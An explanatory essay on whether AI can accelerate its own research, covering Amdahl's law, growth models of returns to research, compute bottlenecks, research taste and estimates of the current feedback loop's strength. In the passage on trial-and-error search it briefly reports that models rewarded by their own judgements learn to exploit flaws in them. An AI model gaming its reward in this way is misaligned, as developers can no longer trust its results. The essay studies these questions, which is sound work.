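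Progress could therefore sustain itself through shallow changes alone if enough of them remain undiscovered, and would need deep ideas only if too few do. Nobody knows how many remain. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues roughly estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI's contributions to its own development were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

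The model leaves out that a deep, original idea can create new easy improvements. Later contestants, for example, kept building on the borrowed skip connections. If only people have such ideas, agents will repeatedly use up the easy improvements and wait for more. But "low" in this model means within an agent's reach, so an idea that is too deep for one generation of agents may be easy for the next.

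### The part that stays slow

Suppose that choosing problems and interpreting results take 10 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes the other work 12 times as fast. The remaining 90 days shrink to 7.5, so the project takes 17.5 days and runs about 5.7 times as fast. If the other work took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than 10 times as fast. As a formula, Amdahl's law is:

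speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

where s is the share of the work that stays at human speed and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Share at human speed | Rest 12 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

The share of research that stays slow may be larger than a list of tasks suggests. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that big research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no neat category. He thinks that, for now, combining people with AI will speed up research more than giving AI ever larger tasks to do alone.

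Moving people freed from coding to the slow part of research can bring a laboratory up to the speed-up in the formula, but not beyond it. For example, a laboratory of ten people finishes one project a month if each project takes one person-month of judgement and nine of implementation. If AI cuts the nine months to 0.75 and everyone can do both kinds of work, the laboratory finishes 10 / 1.75, or about 5.7, projects a month. If only one of the ten has the necessary judgement, it still finishes one.

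Several people may be able to finish a single project sooner by sharing the thinking, but this won't help much if good judgement is as rare as Tom Davidson suggests.

Improving AI's own taste reduces the slow share of the work. Once coding is fast enough, a modest gain in judgement speeds up a project more than a large gain in coding. In the 100-day example, halving the time spent on judgement would cut the project to 12.5 days, a speed-up of 8 times. Doubling the speed of implementation again, from 12 to 24 times, would give a speed-up of only 7.3 times.

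A company might also hand decisions to AI before it makes them as well as people do. Suppose a person takes 10 days to choose a project and half of her choices succeed, while a model chooses instantly and only a quarter of its choices succeed. If each project takes 7.5 days to implement, the person needs an average of 35 days per success and the model needs 30. The model is faster despite its worse taste, but it uses twice as many experiments per success.

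### More experiments instead of better choices

A company has to pay for those extra experiments. FrontierML, a benchmark described by Clark in *Import AI 481*, lets agents spend money on data and computing for 21 machine-learning tasks. The best agent, running on Opus 5.5, gained 45.4 points with $10 per task and 58.8 with $200. A human researcher gained 56 and 66.1 with the same budgets. With 20 times the money, the agent beat the human's $10 result, but it still trailed the human when both had $200.

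Karpathy expects the leading companies to rely on this kind of search. According to Fortune (2026), he imagines a swarm of agents that tune small models and move the most promising ideas to larger and larger models, with people contributing "on the edges" if at all. He concedes that this is much more complex at scale than it was for his own agent, which had only 630 lines of code to work on.

The time and compute needed for each trial are a harder problem than the amount of code. Karpathy's agent needed about five minutes per trial. If each trial took a week, running 700 of them one after another would take more than 13 years. Running them in parallel would save time but require more chips. Testing ideas on small models first uses less compute, but researchers could discard ideas whose advantage appears only in large models. If the 2025 estimate of the transformer's value is right, some of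 the most valuable ideas are the hardest to judge from small tests.

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best on parts of AI development where trials take little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. They expect less from agents in pretraining, the first stage of training, where testing whether a change works at full size takes a lot of compute. Searching by trial and error also requires a reliable way to score results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that models improve by training on their own output where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where they can't. Models trained on rewards they assign themselves learn to exploit flaws in their own judgements.

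Experiments that use little compute can therefore replace some research taste, but this works least well where experiments are slow, compute-intensive or hard to score. A person or a model still has to decide which small-scale result to test in a large training run.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Seventeen described a gradual path from AI that helps with programming to AI that makes scientific discoveries by itself. One company scientist thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. On that view, the need for original ideas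 is hardly a separate obstacle to faster AI research.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. Company staff know about unpublished results, but they also work for businesses that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Field and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who think basic constraints or diminishing returns will prevent an explosion.

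The interviews show the range of arguments better than they show how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews also took place before the rapid gains in experimental taste that *TasteVal* measured from December 2025.

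Those gains helped change Clark's forecast. In October, he wrote in *Import AI 476* that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He cited *TasteVal* and AI breakthroughs in mathematics that seemed creative. He gave no new probability. If his May figures were running totals, he had already given 2027 and 2028 about a 30% chance each, so the change may be small.

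Clark's two reasons support different premises. The gains on *TasteVal* were in designing experiments, not in invention, so they are weak evidence that AI can produce the heterodox insights he had considered missing. The mathematical results are better evidence of originality, but he had warned in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. He also has an interest in the outcome because he co-founded Anthropic, whose model ranked first on *TasteVal*.

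Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, is more doubtful that AI is close to improving itself without people. In Hyperdimensional (2026), he uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways or programmers use software to write software. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which he believes has never happened.

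Ball takes METR's findings at Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, because he suspects people still specify most of the tasks. He nevertheless expects that weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever over the next year or so. The distinction supports his policy position of requiring outside evaluators and audits but not banning the use of AI in AI research.

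Ball distinguishes strong from weak recursion by who is in control, not by who has the ideas. If a model trained its successor by following a published recipe, that would be strong recursion without any originality. It would still be weak recursion if a model gave a researcher a brilliant new design, because she would decide whether to use it.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about control in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper that the research organisation RAND funded itself. They report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though undisclosed systems might. They also found that neither the leading AI companies nor the main hardware makers systematically report how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes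 from AI-generated ideas.

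## Growth models of self-improving AI research

Growth models quantify how much more research better AI can do and how much harder each further improvement is to find. These two effects determine whether progress fizzles out or explodes. Companies publish few measurements of either effect, so forecasters estimate them from past progress, staff surveys and benchmarks.

### The simplest model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can produce, and let Q be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define the returns to research, r, as the number of times S doubles whenever Q doubles:

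S = Q^r

If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as good. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research in a month. With suitable units, Q therefore grows at the rate S:

dQ/dt = S = Q^r

Dividing by Q gives the proportional growth rate of Q, which is Q^(r − 1). S grows r times as fast as Q, so:

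growth rate of S = r × Q^(r − 1)

Q keeps rising, so the outcome depends on r. If r is above 1, growth accelerates, and in the equations S becomes infinite in finite time. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows.

Doubling times follow the same pattern. Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much AI capacity is available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1 − r)/r), times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

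| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4.0 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.4 months |

With r = 1.2, the equations imply infinitely many doublings in about nine months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware can do, though they see no reason why those limits should be just above human level.

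Research gets harder in every row of the table, including the ones that end in an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate, which economists describe as ideas becoming harder to find. Rising difficulty rules out an explosion only if it outpaces the growth of the AI workforce, which in this model means that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

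### Why a faster pace is not yet an explosion

Suppose that human researchers double the level of software every six months, and that full automation cuts the first doubling to one month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 1.35 months, 1.8 months, 2.4 months and so on. After six doublings and about 14 months, software is 64 times as good, but the next doubling takes six months again. Anyone measuring progress at the start would find it six times as fast as before, even though it was already slowing down.

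A fizzle can still bring rapid change. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. Software would double about 30 times in the first year, which they equate to five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year would add roughly a year and a half of progress at that pace, and the third roughly one year.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

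In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for continuing acceleration by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. The simple model produces a hyperbola when r is above 1. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models caused it, so it may have been a one-time increase in pace.

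### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, they use a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. They divide this by about 7%, the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States over several decades, to get an r of about 4. The other estimates come from analyses by Epoch AI.

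| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate uses the number of people publishing in the field to measure research effort. It also measures the efficiency of training a model, while the feedback loop depends on how efficiently a trained model runs and how capable it is.

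They then adjust for gains that these measures miss. Improvements made after training, such as better software around a model, might double r, and so might new capabilities. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made past software gains while their supply of chips was growing. These adjustments, which rest mostly on judgement, are large compared with the distance between the estimates and 1.

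Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene. They were reluctant to publish a figure in case readers took it too seriously. In practice, companies would probably keep buying chips, which makes some kind of explosion more likely than this software-only estimate.

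Retraining adds a further delay. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time approaches 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 20 months, as the number of runs grows. If each run takes 75% as long, the total approaches eight months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models. Eth and Davidson think retraining is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, but concede that r might not stay above 1 if runs also had to keep getting shorter.

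### When experiments need chips

The simplest model has one input, the work of AI researchers. In practice, research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is:

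research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and E is experiment compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how research output changes when the number of AI researchers grows but experiment compute does not.

| Growth in AI researchers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
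| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise output above a ceiling, which is 2 in this example, much as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but output rises only with the square root of labour. An explosion then requires r above 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware.

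That threshold falls if better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an experiment that once needed a thousand chips needs only ten, the same data centre can run a hundred times as many. Eth and Davidson think this effect may be enough to sustain rapid progress. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also say that AI researchers could design better experiments, find bugs in them before they run, and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Research could also move towards prompting and other areas that need little computing power.

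Much of this depends on whether small experiments stay informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, efficiency gains go into larger experiments rather than more experiments. Historical estimates of r may also be too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed, because each past increase in scale gave researchers new easy improvements to find.

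Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a more extreme possibility with a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale gives this concern some support. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected to have more chips every year, and might have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed.

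No one has measured σ well enough to settle the argument. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would double progress, σ is low.

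### Taste as a multiplier on experiment compute

Better taste acts like additional chips, so E in the formula above becomes taste × E. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of AI researchers only doubles research output when their taste stays the same, but raises it 18-fold when their taste also becomes ten times as good.

Better research taste could ease the experiment bottleneck even if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. The effect is limited, because a researcher with perfect judgement would still need some experiments.

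The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has a parameter for how quickly research taste improves with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Once AI has automated coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on this parameter.

In some simulations, better taste leads to better models, which have even better taste, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity" because improvements in taste alone are enough to produce it.

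A rough calculation shows why the parameter matters so much. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes taste about 1.5 times as good if taste doubles every 8 points, and almost twice as good if it doubles every 4.6 points. If taste-adjusted experiments were the only input to research, an explosion would require an r of about 1.8 in the first case but only just over 1 in the second. The AI Futures Model is more complicated, but faster growth in taste makes an explosion easier there too.

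Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that figure with the 4.6 points they had measured on *TasteVal* since December 2025 and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With *TasteVal*'s estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
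| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations and not forecasts. The results depend on four assumptions:

1. Taste improves as quickly per ECI point in frontier research as it does on *TasteVal*'s tasks, which use one chip and give quick, reliable scores.
2. The rate since December 2025 continues for the whole period of the forecast.
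3. Skill at choosing problems, which *TasteVal* does not test, improves as quickly as skill at designing experiments.
4. Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The assumption about choosing problems has the least evidence. If that skill improves more slowly, Jaffe and Sherburn's results are upper bounds. It is also uncertain whether the recent fast growth in taste will continue. Taste had doubled only every 15.7 points before December 2025, and one fast period of less than a year is a short basis for a forecast that runs to 2028 or beyond. Progress could also slow if later gains require inventions, because *TasteVal* found none.

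The estimate of 4.6 points is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo originally assumed. The data favour faster improvement, but the jump from 51% to 88% comes from using the central estimate alone.

### How strong the loop is now

The AI Futures Model simulates a future in which AI has taken over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

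loop strength = returns to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. For the returns to research, which correspond to r, they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity, they use 6.5 ECI points per e-fold (about 2.7-fold) gain in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. For the product to reach 1, research effort must then grow by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point.

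Research effort has to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude in the system card for Mythos Preview. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives:

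ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The loop strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Each doubling of efficiency yields about 50% more research effort, not the 100% needed. The calculation is rough, partly because it uses the survey for one model and the ECI score for another. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker.

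But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the current figure to be higher. One sign of this is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI can have only a small effect on research while companies spend little on running it, so the loop should strengthen as that spending grows.

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He stresses that the tasks OpenAI's models complete reliably without help are short, while autonomous research would require AI to link many such tasks over weeks or months. He expects AI to become able to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledges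 that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### What drives the disagreement

Much of the gap between these results comes from different estimates of how much AI now helps researchers. The table shows what Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives for several estimates, with each gain spread over the same 16 ECI points.

| Gain in research effort from AI | Growth per ECI point | Loop strength (more than 1 needed) |
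|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's spring survey of technical workers) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (high end of that survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.01 |

A loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach a strength of 1 now has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The low end of METR's survey falls within that range, so a result like Naam's follows from a modest estimate of AI's help. Kwa, who thinks coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, would put the loop's strength above 0.28. None of these inputs is a controlled measurement, and METR has warned that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

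In informal polls this autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated a 12-fold gain. That would just reach the threshold if the model were 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is probably further ahead, which would lower the gain per point.

The models also disagree about whether to include taste. Cunningham and colleagues leave it for later work, so in their model a more capable AI helps only by doing more research with the same inference compute. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiment compute about 15% more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151).

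That is almost exactly the required rate, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments chosen by AI. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on such experiments and half on running AI researchers. The condition is then:

0.5 × 0.151 + 0.5 × γ > 0.154

Here γ is how much more research work an AI does for each additional ECI point when the compute it uses for thinking stays the same. The condition holds if γ is above about 0.157. Jaffe and Sherburn use a stricter threshold of about 0.21, which is enough for the condition to hold under almost any split of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and most of that range is above the stricter threshold.

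However, this result applies to a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays for human researchers, γ has to be in the upper half of its range for the result to hold. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, no value in the range is high enough. People still direct the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the favourable result applies to a possible future rather than to either company today.

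Because of this difference in timing, the forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself while people direct the research, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, but become strong enough after full automation, as Eth and Davidson think may happen. The forecasts differ mainly on how far r, the need for chips and the quality of AI's judgement will limit research by then.

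METR's November findings narrow the range a little. METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace. Suppose that better software normally provides half of all progress and more computing power provides the rest. If AI sped up only the software half, it raised that half from 0.5 to 1.2, a 2.4-fold increase. Over 16 ECI points, that increase works out to about 5.5% per point and a loop strength of 0.36.

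That is above what the low end of METR's survey implies, but well below 1. If the true pace is three times the old one, the top of the range METR considers plausible, the same calculation gives a strength of about 0.58. Anthropic's newest models have probably gained more than 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would reduce both figures.

However, an average could hide a recent change. Staff estimates of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the later internal model. If research effort actually doubled and the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart, the loop would have been above the threshold over that interval. But the only evidence for the doubling is the informal polls, and METR's published findings do not include a reliable figure for the gain from one model to the next. They also do not establish the value of r or how far thinking can replace experiments.

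Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to run randomised trials that measure how much increases in model capability increase research output. A company could assign its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others for several months. If the models were five ECI points apart, the teams with the newer model would have to do a little more than twice as much research to meet the condition.
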